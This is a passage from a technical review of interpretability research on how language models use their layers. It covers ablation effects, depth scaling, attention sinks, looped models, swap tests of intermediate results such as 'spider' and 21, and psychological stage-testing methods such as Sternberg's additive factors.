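λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. The slope γ shows how a component responds to the signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 followed a sloping line, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. The 52 with a negative slope already oppose the signal in the intact model, and their opposition disappears along with the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked, as we would expect for a choice between two answers.

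Deleting a component can therefore measure its net effect correctly without showing how large the opposing contributions were. Suppose that the head in Rushing and Nanda's example adds 0.5 to the score and a later component always responds by subtracting 0.3. Deleting the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.2 even though no backup is involved. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so their ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold for whole models. The extra contribution from an attention layer in Chinchilla could still be a true backup.

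### More steps or smaller ones?

If models used their depth for longer chains of computation, a deeper model should do things in its extra layers that a shallower one can't. Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for evidence of this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten arithmetic word problems and measured how much the output of every later layer changed.

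Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' work considerably. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction about as much but changed later layers' work much less, so the late layers seem to work largely independently of one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers only at earlier words, the predictions for later words barely changed, except when they skipped one of a few layers near the top.

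Another experiment replaced the hidden state at one position with an uninformative average to find how deep into the network the model still needed that position. When Llama 3.1 8B solved an arithmetic problem, it needed every number until about the middle of the network, including numbers used in later steps of the calculation. If it had worked through the steps in order, it should have needed those later numbers in deeper layers.

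To compare models of different depth, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps that predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the separately trained 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model had repeated the smaller one's work and then gone further, its early layers should have matched the whole of the smaller model. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. The first and last layers should correspond anyway, since both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one. The match in between is more informative, but a linear map can fit well and still miss a small amount of new computation.

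Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers work like an ensemble, each making a similar estimate with its own error. Averaging then explains how much extra depth helps. If the errors e of L layers are independent and each has variance σ², the average has a squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e_\ell\right)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

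so doubling the number of layers should halve this part of the error. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as depth to the power of 1.2, give or take 0.3. That is consistent with the predicted power of 1. In Pythia models, the first and last layers turn the hidden state by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers turn it by small, similar amounts that shrink as models get deeper. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) traces the ensemble-like behaviour to the nonlinearity of attention.

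Many small steps along a smooth path could produce a similar power law. Liu and colleagues favour averaging as the explanation because neighbouring layers push the state in nearly unrelated directions, and because small networks they trained for comparison behaved the same way. But their loss is an average over all text, so a few tokens on which layers do build on one another would barely affect it.

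Later work partly supports Csordás and colleagues. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed stable in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Curth and colleagues partly disagree, because they found limited evidence that harder stories settle later in some larger models. The architecture doesn't seem to rule out longer chains either. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used more layers. The effect was strongest in a model that reuses its layers.

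### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the network into three parts. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the way through, many heads move little information because they direct much of their attention to the first token, which carries little meaning. In the last 15%, attention becomes selective again and the model refines its prediction.

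The middle part begins when the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes enormous, growing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this must make the hidden states look compressed. Put the states of all tokens in a table with one row each. If M is the squared length of the first row and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, a single direction accounts for at least this share of the total:

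$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

If the first row is 100 times as long as each of the 99 others, the share is 99%, whatever the others contain. "Compression" in this sense is therefore not evidence that the model has condensed the question into its essentials.

An intervention in Llama 3 8B supports their explanation. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, the compression disappeared and attention heads no longer concentrated on that token. This is good causal evidence for what produces the pattern, but it doesn't show that the model needs the pattern to reach its verdicts. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026), models with an added gate on their attention showed no clear compressed phase, which is a reason to doubt that compression is essential.

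The first token's state also grows at a fixed layer in each model. In Pythia 410M this is layer 5 for every input, so easy and hard questions enter the middle part at the same point. But how strongly heads then focus on the first token varies with the prompt.

The three parts help explain why probes and lenses seem to find the answer at different depths. On multiple-choice questions, probes worked best between 25 and 75% of the way through the layers, while the logit lens's accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60% and then rose. So information useful for classifying a text is easiest to read in the middle layers, before the model has converted its answer into a next-token prediction.

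These boundaries don't match the halfway point where Lad and colleagues place their main transition or the change at depth 0.38 in Sonnet 4.5's Jacobian readouts. The studies used different models and measured different things, so there is no reason to expect their boundaries to agree. A boundary found with one measure doesn't necessarily mark the start of a stage found with another.

### Models that reuse their layers

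Looped models run the same block of layers several times before they produce a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that the stages mostly recur in every loop. If stages depended on how much processing had already happened, the first loop might look like the early part of an ordinary model and the last loop like the late part.

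Researchers measured how widely each layer spreads its attention in four looped models. In Ouro, which was trained with loops from the start, each loop resembled a complete pass through an ordinary Llama model. Parcae's loops resembled a version of Parcae trained to run its block only once. A Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops kept separate layers for the beginning and end and repeated only the middle stages.

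Some of this repetition is built in, because each layer has the same weights in every loop. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention must stabilize if the hidden states do. More surprisingly, training leads a single loop to resemble a whole ordinary model. In Ouro, the early layers of later loops undo some of the previous loop's work by moving the state away from a form in which the logit lens can read the answer. Later layers then restore that form.

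The stages can also break down. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro for more loops than it had used in training, its hidden states kept drifting and its stages changed. To test whether instability was responsible, they trained small Parcae models that differed in how much of the previous state each loop carried over. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the stages stayed the same up to 128 loops, although training had used at most 16. With a factor of 1, the stages drifted and the model's predictions got worse.

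Huginn, the fourth model, is an exception in another way. Its attention pattern matched that of no ordinary model the researchers knew of, probably because it normalises the residual stream at every layer. But probes trained to pick the right answer to science questions improved markedly over its first ten or so loops and then levelled off. Repeated processing can therefore make an answer easier for a probe to read, even in a model without the usual stages.

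## Whether later layers use results computed by earlier ones

A serial stage requires one layer to compute a particular result and a later layer to use it. Deleting or reordering layers shows how much a model depends on them, but not whether they pass results on in this way.

The most direct test is to replace an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes to match. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model that works in steps first identifies the animal and then recalls its number of legs:

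$$m = f(\text{prompt}), \qquad \text{answer} = g(m)$$

Here m is the unspoken middle term, "spider". A researcher has to find it in the hidden states, show that it appears before the answer, and replace it with another animal without changing the prompt. If the replacement is "ant", the model should answer 6. Removing "spider" would be less convincing, because a damaged model can give a wrong answer for many reasons, while replacing it should produce a specific answer.

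The order in which layers contribute is even weaker evidence that later layers use earlier results. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) estimated how much each component of GPT-2 Large contributes to the answers to 100 two-step questions. Feed-forward blocks dominated in layers 0 to 10, a second cluster of feed-forward blocks was active around layers 17 to 22, and both attention and feed-forward blocks contributed strongly in the last seven layers. This could mean that the model recalls one fact and then uses it to find another, or only that the three groups add evidence independently.

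### Swapping the middle term

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several replacement tests. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state. For the spider question, let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant":

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

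Multiplying the state by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each direction in the state, and σ swaps the two amounts. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true middle term. The answer implied by the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the lens's direction may capture only part of how the model represents a concept.

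In a second test, Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of the middle term without using the lens. For each of 90 questions, they averaged the hidden states from other prompts that implied the same middle term through different clues. They measured this average relative to the other middle terms and split it into a part that 25 lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part carried about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the middle term's lens readings at their original values. So the later layers mostly use the part of the representation that the lens can read.

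Different operations can also use the same representation. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, each answer changed to the correct one for China. The prompts name France, so this doesn't test the use of a result the prompt leaves unstated, but a fixed push towards one answer is unlikely to explain all three changes. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, ranging from 42 of 48 for countries to none of 48 for numbers.

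### Country and capital in parallel

A swap can produce the predicted answer even if the model never uses the middle term to find it. The commissioned review considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might get a general idea of Frenchness from "champagne" and the idea of a capital from the question, then add them to get Paris. Write f for Frenchness, n for being a country and k for being a capital, so that

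$$\mathrm{France} = f + n, \qquad \mathrm{Paris} = f + k$$

If g is the Chinese counterpart of f, then replacing the middle term and replacing the answer change the state in the same way:

$$\mathrm{China} - \mathrm{France} = g - f, \qquad \mathrm{Beijing} - \mathrm{Paris} = g - f$$

Swapping France for China would therefore produce Beijing even if no layer retrieved a country's capital. But if this explanation is right, the two swaps should also be about equally effective at every depth.

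In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle term took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. A swap does nothing if the state contains neither of the two concepts, so the answer swap's failure at the earlier depths suggests that the model hasn't computed the answer yet. The result is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that swapping "spider" works only because its direction contains a little of "8".

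The reviewer thinks this makes the parallel account unlikely for Anthropic's models. It may still be right for some questions, because the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in the Qwen replication. A median over successful trials also doesn't rule out that Sonnet answers some questions in parallel.

A single answer can involve both steps that use earlier results and steps that don't. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of that study, reports that the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas, then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to predict Austin. Reaching Austin depends on first identifying Texas, but recognizing that the question asks for a capital does not. The researchers also replaced an operation inside the model, rather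 than an intermediate result. When they changed "antonym" to "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

The dependence may be only partial when there are more steps. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on 40 questions about the capital of the country whose flag appears in an image. One asked which administrative division contains that capital. Replacing the country inside the model could redirect the final answer, but replacing the capital as well gave better control. The second replacement helped either because the first left some of the original country in place or because information about the original capital reached the answer by a route that bypassed the country.

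### Successive values in arithmetic

The best evidence for a longer chain comes from a single arithmetic problem, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Its intermediate values are 21 and 42, and its answer is 49. Gurnee and colleagues tracked all three in Opus 4.5, then replaced each one without using the lens. To do this, they averaged the hidden states from many prompts in which the intermediate result had some other value v, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference at a single layer.

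| Value | Depth at which the lens first ranks it top | Depth at which replacing it changes the answer | Answer implied by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 0.71 | around 0.71 | 2v + 7 |
| 42 | about 0.79 | around 0.79 | v + 7 |
| 49 | last few layers | last few layers | v |

Replacing 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. If 21 merely added support for 49 to a running total, replacing it near the output should still have changed that total. The replacement had no effect there, as we would expect if a previous layer had already used 21 to compute 42. The averages are also unlikely to have contained the final answer, because the replacement should then have worked near the output too.

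In Sonnet 4.5, using the lens to replace 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because 63 led to different answers depending on which step it entered, the swaps can't have worked by pushing the output towards one fixed number. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

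The lens shows much less about how the model gets 21. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the part of the state that the lens can read. A chain of results read with the lens may therefore be missing some early steps.

The steps may also be less sharply separated than they look. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so depths 0.71 and 0.79 are only two sampled layers apart. The commissioned reviewer notes that several unsampled layers probably lie between neighbouring points, so it is hard to say how abrupt each change is. The reviewer still finds the order clear and considers the replacements made without the lens good supporting evidence. The three values rise through the lens's ranking together before they separate, so their first appearance in the lens doesn't show when the model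 computes them.

This could be reconciled with Csordás and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B needed every number in an arithmetic problem until about the middle of the network. A model could copy all the numbers to the last position by then and combine them there in order. The models also differ greatly in ability, and Llama may compute differently.

### Three ranges of depth

Both intermediate values appear in what Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace, the middle of three ranges of layers. In the early layers, which they call sensory, the model processes its input. In the workspace, it holds concepts that may be neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, which they call motor, it prepares the next token.

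They found the boundaries by comparing the lens's directions at every pair of layers. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, checks whether tokens whose directions are similar at one layer are also similar at another. The layers fell into a block covering roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a small late one. Four other measures changed at about the same depths:

| Measure | Before about 0.38 | From 0.38 to about 0.92 | After about 0.92 |
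|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increases | Jumps |
| How strongly the readout favours a few tokens | Hardly at all | Increases | Falls |
| How long the same top token persists across nearby positions | Near chance | Longer | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the state's dimensions that the lens's directions span | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

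These measures all rely on the same lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the lens fails in the first third of the network, several of the measures would change at the depth where it starts to work. The experiment that blended two countries' input vectors gives some independent support for the boundary at 0.38, but the response changed gradually from smooth to abrupt, between depths of about 0.21 and 0.42.

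Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sampling only some layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, that some models change more gradually, and that they placed the late boundary partly after seeing the results. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer found four or five overlapping bands, two or three of which made up the middle range.

The three ranges are therefore good candidates for descriptive stages, and the swaps give some evidence that the middle one has its own function. But we can infer little from the boundaries about whether later layers depend on earlier results, since the model computes 42 from 21 within the middle range.

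### Answers that appear before their middle terms

In longer chains of facts, the final answer can sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the terms that should lead to it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-step questions that the models had answered correctly. Using a method called Patchscopes, they copied hidden states into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe them in words. They recorded the earliest layer at which the description named each term in the chain.

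On two-step questions, the middle term appeared before the answer, as expected if the model works through the steps in order. On four-step questions in Llama, the answer appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first middle term appeared at the subject's position at layer 5.6. This casts some doubt on the idea that models always work in order. But the earliest appearance is a very sensitive measure, so a faint association between the subject and the answer might be enough to make the answer appear early. The model could still need the middle terms to settle on that answer.

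Liu and colleagues, who call this early information an "intuition-like" signal, added noise to the question's subject, saved the resulting hidden states, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, inserting them in early layers at the last few positions lowered the right answer's probability more than inserting them at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama, inserting them at the subject had a much larger effect.

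This shows that the early states influence the answer, but adding noise can't show what information the later layers use. Testing that would require replacing the early states with ones that carry a different early answer and checking how the later layers respond. According to Liu and colleagues, the signal runs alongside the recall of facts at the subject. Attention carries information only forwards through the text, so a signal at the last position can't affect that recall, although it can bias the final choice.

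Their review of earlier work also includes evidence on both sides. Copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones has improved models' answers to multi-step questions, perhaps because the models had computed the intermediate result too late for the layers that use it. But models can still answer some of these questions after researchers remove their knowledge of the first fact, which suggests that they can reach the answer more directly.

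### Two routes to one sum

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once rather than through a single chain of steps. One route estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

If the estimate became readable first, a lens might show numbers in the low nineties and then 95. This would look like a rough guess being corrected, even though the last-digit route doesn't use the estimate. Replacing each result separately would show whether one route depends on the other. Changing the estimate to about 62 should give an answer of 65, and changing the last digit to 4 should give 94. Neither change should affect the other route's result.

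Two routes can run in parallel and still supply the inputs to a later step that depends on both. Gurnee and colleagues examined a learned feature that approximates part of a feed-forward block and is active when a sum ends in 95. Its input weights respond to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Its output promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses nearby competitors.

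In other accounts of addition, models also do several computations in parallel. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that represents numbers as positions on several circles and adds them separately on each. To add 6 and 8 on the circle with five positions, it adds their positions, 1 and 3, to get 4. On the circle with ten, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, which wraps around to position 4. Goodfire tested this by strengthening all the circles together, which is better evidence for the whole mechanism than for the independence of each sum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose instead that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

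Whether arithmetic counts as serial depends partly on which steps we examine. A model can compute 36 + 59 by parallel routes and still, in another problem, need the intermediate result 21 before it can compute 42.

### When the early answer is wrong

"Spider" and 21 are intermediate results that lead to the right answer, while Chicago is a wrong answer that competes with it. If later layers correct an early guess of Chicago, they must use that guess as an input. None of the studies of tempting wrong answers has tested this by replacing the early guess and measuring how the later layers respond.

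One of Gurnee and colleagues' tests involves a choice between two options. The model read a series of choices ending in A and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat A or switch to B. Before the answer, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping these words reversed the choice in both directions. The verdict therefore depended on an intermediate result, but that result was a strategy for choosing an answer. The test also didn't require the model to overcome a tempting wrong answer.

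The replacement test has to work differently for Chicago. If we replaced Chicago with Peoria in the middle layers, a model that corrects its guesses should still answer Springfield. What should change is the contribution of the later layers, which should now suppress Peoria. Suppose that Chicago leads by a at some middle layer. The later layers add an amount e for Springfield whatever the lead, and a further amount r for every unit of that lead:

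$$\text{final log-odds} = -a + e + r\,a$$

In the invented Illinois table, a is 1.6 at layer 20 and the final log-odds is 2.5. Very different values of r fit those numbers:

| Response to the lead, r | Independent evidence, e | Final log-odds | Final log-odds if we erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

With r = 0, the later layers don't respond to Chicago's lead, and erasing it helps Springfield by the full 1.6. With r = 0.5, they partly counteract the lead, much as many of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested counteract an earlier signal. Erasing the wrong answer makes the right one less likely only when r is greater than 1, in which case the model would be using the wrong answer to rule it out.

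Gurnee and colleagues found this last kind of effect in a different task. They gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. One question asked which country the sentence described, and another asked for a country it did not describe. The researchers used 63 items for which the model normally did well on both questions.

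Removing the direction for "France" at depths of 0.38 to 0.54 hardly affected the first question. On the second question, removing it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France", the one country it was supposed to avoid. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. Removing the "France" direction at depths of 0.75 to 0.92 made the model less likely to answer "France" on both questions. The model therefore seems to use an early representation of France to avoid saying "France" later.

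Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a correction, but its instruction makes France a necessary step, because the model has to identify the country the sentence describes in order to avoid naming it. Answering "What is the capital of Illinois?" doesn't require a step involving Chicago.

A broader ablation in the same study is also inconclusive. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification were almost unaffected, but this doesn't show that those verdicts need no intermediate results, because the ablation spared any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, and a plausible wrong answer would often be one of them.

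The late attention heads in GPT-J that turn right answers into wrong ones also seem able to work without the answer from earlier layers, since they copy labels directly from the examples in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues didn't test this by replacing the earlier answer.

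## What the words "heuristic" and "deliberation" claim about layers

Even if the Peoria test showed that later layers correct an early guess, it wouldn't show that the guess was a heuristic (a mental shortcut) or that the correction was deliberation. A thermostat corrects errors without deliberating. "Heuristic" and "deliberation" come from a theory of human thinking, so they mean more than "early" and "late".

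### Two types of thinking in people

The idea is ancient, but *Radna memorija kao distinktivno svojstvo između obrade tipa 1 i tipa 2* credits experiments by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in the 1970s with giving it empirical support. In the puzzle they studied, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. People tended to pick the cards that the rule mentioned, whether or not those were the right ones, and then explained the choice as if they had reasoned their way to it. Wason and Evans proposed that one process made the choice and another produced the explanation. In this early version of the idea, the second process justified the choice and did not correct it.

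Later authors added many more contrasts. Evans (2008) sorted the attributes that different theories gave to the two systems, "somewhat arbitrarily", into four categories. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the names System 1 and System 2 famous.

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe Type 1 processes as running by themselves and supplying a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 processes intervene. They define Type 2 processing by just two features. It relies heavily on working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it, and it supports hypothetical thinking, or considering a possibility without treating it as a fact. Other features, such as slowness, often accompany Type 2 processing but don't define it.

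Evans and Stanovich were answering many earlier critics. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul had objected in 2009 that two-system theories were conceptually unclear and rested on weak evidence. Wang, in *Dual Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, also lists Gerd Gigerenzer, Arie Kruglanski and Magda Osman among the critics. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, objects to the narrower definition because a default answer plus an occasional intervention looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

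In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized the division into two types itself. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts that they described some processes that people don't intend but can control, and others that people can't control but that take mental effort. If these features can occur separately, a process's speed is weak evidence of whether it is also unconscious or effortless. In the exchange that ended with *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Evans, Stanovich and three other theorists replied that dual-process theorists had already rejected the view that all the features must occur together.

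This dispute matters for language models because a curve across layers usually shows only one of these features, the order in which answers appear. It may also show which answer is correct, but correctness doesn't separate the two types. *Fast logic?* (2017), by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, showed this by asking people for a first answer under time pressure and memory load, then letting them think and answer again. People who ended with the right answer had often given it the first time, so an early wrong answer that gives way to a right one isn't the usual human pattern.

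### Does a forward pass fit the definition?

A forward pass shares some features of deliberation and lacks others.

| Feature of deliberation | In people | In one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| It is optional | The default answer often stands | Every layer runs on every question |
| It needs working memory | Most estimates give three or four items, which fade within seconds | Attention can retrieve states from any earlier position |
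| A second task disrupts it | Rehearsing digits interferes with reasoning | One test found moderate interference |
| A deadline disrupts it | People fall back on the default | The number of layers is fixed |
| It supports hypotheses | People can reason from a false assumption | A chess network represents moves that nobody has played |

The first row is the biggest problem for the idea that late layers deliberate. People deliberate only some of the time, and much of the theory is about when they do. A model can't skip its late layers on an easy question. Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-20B leave most of their feed-forward weights unused for any one token, but the token still passes through every layer.

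Engagement can also be optional in a weaker sense, where a component runs but doesn't contribute much. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a model that must track how many characters a line contains to predict where the line ends. The Jacobian lens normally shows no sign of this count, but it does when the task requires the model to use the count explicitly. The same information can therefore be in a form the model can report or in one it can't, depending on the task.

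The working-memory row is harder to judge. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of the hidden state that a few lens directions can express, and estimate that it holds about 25 active concepts. Many of the 25 are near-synonyms or aspects of one thing, so the figure can't be compared directly with the human limit, which seems far lower. Later analyses found only one or two coherent ideas per layer, and about six altogether. However, a limit on what one position holds is much less restrictive for a model than a working-memory limit is for a person. The model can retrieve an item from an earlier position if an earlier layer computed it, whereas a person who loses an item from working memory may have lost it for good.

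The evidence on interference is that the model did somewhat worse when it had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. We would expect this if both tasks used the same limited store. But any extra instruction might make a prompt harder, so the test also needs a control instruction of similar length that doesn't ask the model to hold anything in mind.

A network has no real equivalent of a deadline, though cutting off its last layers comes close. Doing so made GPT-J more accurate when the examples in its prompt had false labels, but it made the chess network much weaker over whole games.

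### What a functional analogy can offer

It is useful to call a heart a pump, even though it does the job with different parts than a mechanical pump. Similarly, someone who says a model deliberates may mean only that some part of it does the job deliberation does in people. The lack of feedback loops within a pass doesn't rule this out, because a network can reproduce what a looping network does for as many steps as it has layers.

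An analogy like this is useful if it leads to experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, as the comparison with a global workspace has. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Two of the theory's developers commented on the Anthropic work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) and proposed tests from human research.

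One of these tests, which asks people to avoid a response that comes to mind automatically, inspired the experiment in which a model had to name a country other than France. Another comes from research on conditioning. People and animals can learn to associate two events without awareness if the events overlap in time, but they seem to need awareness if there is a gap. The researchers gave the model sequences in which the first word determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's completions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

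The theory also predicts that changes to the workspace should not disrupt automatic tasks. While a model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "franc" instead of "peseta" when asked for the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

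These results support a distinction between flexible and automatic processing, but not the idea that early layers are intuitive and late layers are deliberative. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states at any layer, so flexible and automatic processing both happen in the same middle layers. The last few layers mostly prepare the next token, whereas deliberation should be most advanced there if it increased with depth.

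Gurnee and colleagues also note limits to their analogy with the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and it broadcasts information forwards through its layers, without the brain's loops. Once it runs out of layers, it can deliberate further only in writing. They don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as they do in the brain. They can predict which tasks will need the J-space only when the difference between flexible and automatic is already clear.

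Outside opinion on the word "workspace" is divided. In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report, and Butlin's group finds the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The group sees signs of this but isn't convinced. The strongest is that the stream works like the workspace in the theory, with specialised modules that all receive the same information. The group doesn't object to the term, but a reader who has seen evidence only for the weakest claim can easily take the word to imply the strongest.

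Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the third of the commentaries Anthropic invited and replicated some of the results on Qwen. He takes no strong position on whether the analogy holds and considers it the least interesting of the paper's claims. He grants that it seems to have led to useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known.

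Dual-process theory has led to fewer tests of this kind. Its main prediction about layers is that the tempting wrong answer leads in the early layers. This prediction failed for syllogisms, where reasoning should have mattered most.

### How psychologists test for stages

For more than 150 years, psychologists have tried to divide thinking into stages they couldn't observe directly. Franciscus Donders published the first method in 1868. He measured how long people took to respond to a signal, and how long they took when they also had to choose between two responses. He reasoned that the difference was the time it took to choose.

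The same subtraction would be easy to try on a model. If the answer to "Name a city in Illinois" settles at layer 16 and the answer to "What is the capital of Illinois?" settles at layer 22, picking out the capital takes six layers only if asking for it adds a step and leaves everything else unchanged. But the model may process the second question differently from the first layer onwards. Critics made the same objection to Donders, that making a task harder can change how people do all of it.

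Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method, from 1969, tests for separate stages without adding or removing one. The experimenter changes two things about a task, separately and together. If each change slows a different stage, and each stage has to finish before the next begins, the two delays should add up. If both changes affect the same stage, the combined delay will usually be larger or smaller than the sum. In one of Sternberg's experiments, people judged whether a digit belonged to a list they had memorised. Both a longer list and a pattern that partly hid the digit slowed them down. After practice, the pattern added about the same delay whatever the length of the list, which suggests that seeing the digit and searching the list were separate stages.

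This example shows how the method might apply to settling depth, with illustrative numbers for an imaginary 40-layer model. One change misspells the state's name, and the other gives the state a city more famous than its capital.

| Question | Settling layer if the effects add | Settling layer if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, no famous rival | 14 | 14 |
| Misspelt, no famous rival | 17 | 17 |
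| Correct spelling, famous rival | 22 | 22 |
| Misspelt, famous rival | 25 | 30 |

The interaction is the difference between the effect of misspelling with a rival and its effect without one:

$$I = (D_{\mathrm{both}} - D_{\mathrm{rival}}) - (D_{\mathrm{misspelt}} - D_{\mathrm{neither}})$$

The difference between the two differences is (25 − 22) − (17 − 14) = 0 in the first column of results and (30 − 22) − (17 − 14) = 5 in the second. By Sternberg's reasoning, the 0 suggests that the model reads the name in one stage and deals with the rival in another, while the 5 suggests that the two changes affect a common stage.

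The running total from the discussion of harder questions would give an interaction, because the right answer overtakes the wrong one at layer B/s, where B is the wrong answer's initial lead and s is what each layer adds for the right one. Suppose that a famous rival raises B from 2 to 3 and a misspelling lowers s from 0.2 to 0.1. The right answer then overtakes at layer 10 with neither change, 15 with the rival, 20 with the misspelling and 30 with both. Adding the two separate delays would give layer 25, so the interaction is again 5. An additive result would therefore be evidence against this kind of running total, which a single log-odds curve can't provide.

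It still wouldn't prove that the model has separate stages. In 1979 James McClelland analysed what he called a cascade, in which every process runs all the time and continuously passes partial results to the next. He showed that a cascade can produce almost perfectly additive effects. For a model, let x be how far it has recognised the state and y how far it has settled on the capital. Both start at 0 and change with the layer ℓ:

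$$\frac{dx}{d\ell} = a\,(1 - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{d\ell} = b\,(x - y)$$

The second process starts at once and works with whatever the first has produced so far. Say that the answer settles when y reaches 0.8. If b is well above a, this happens at about

$$\ell \approx \frac{1.61}{a} + \frac{1}{b}$$

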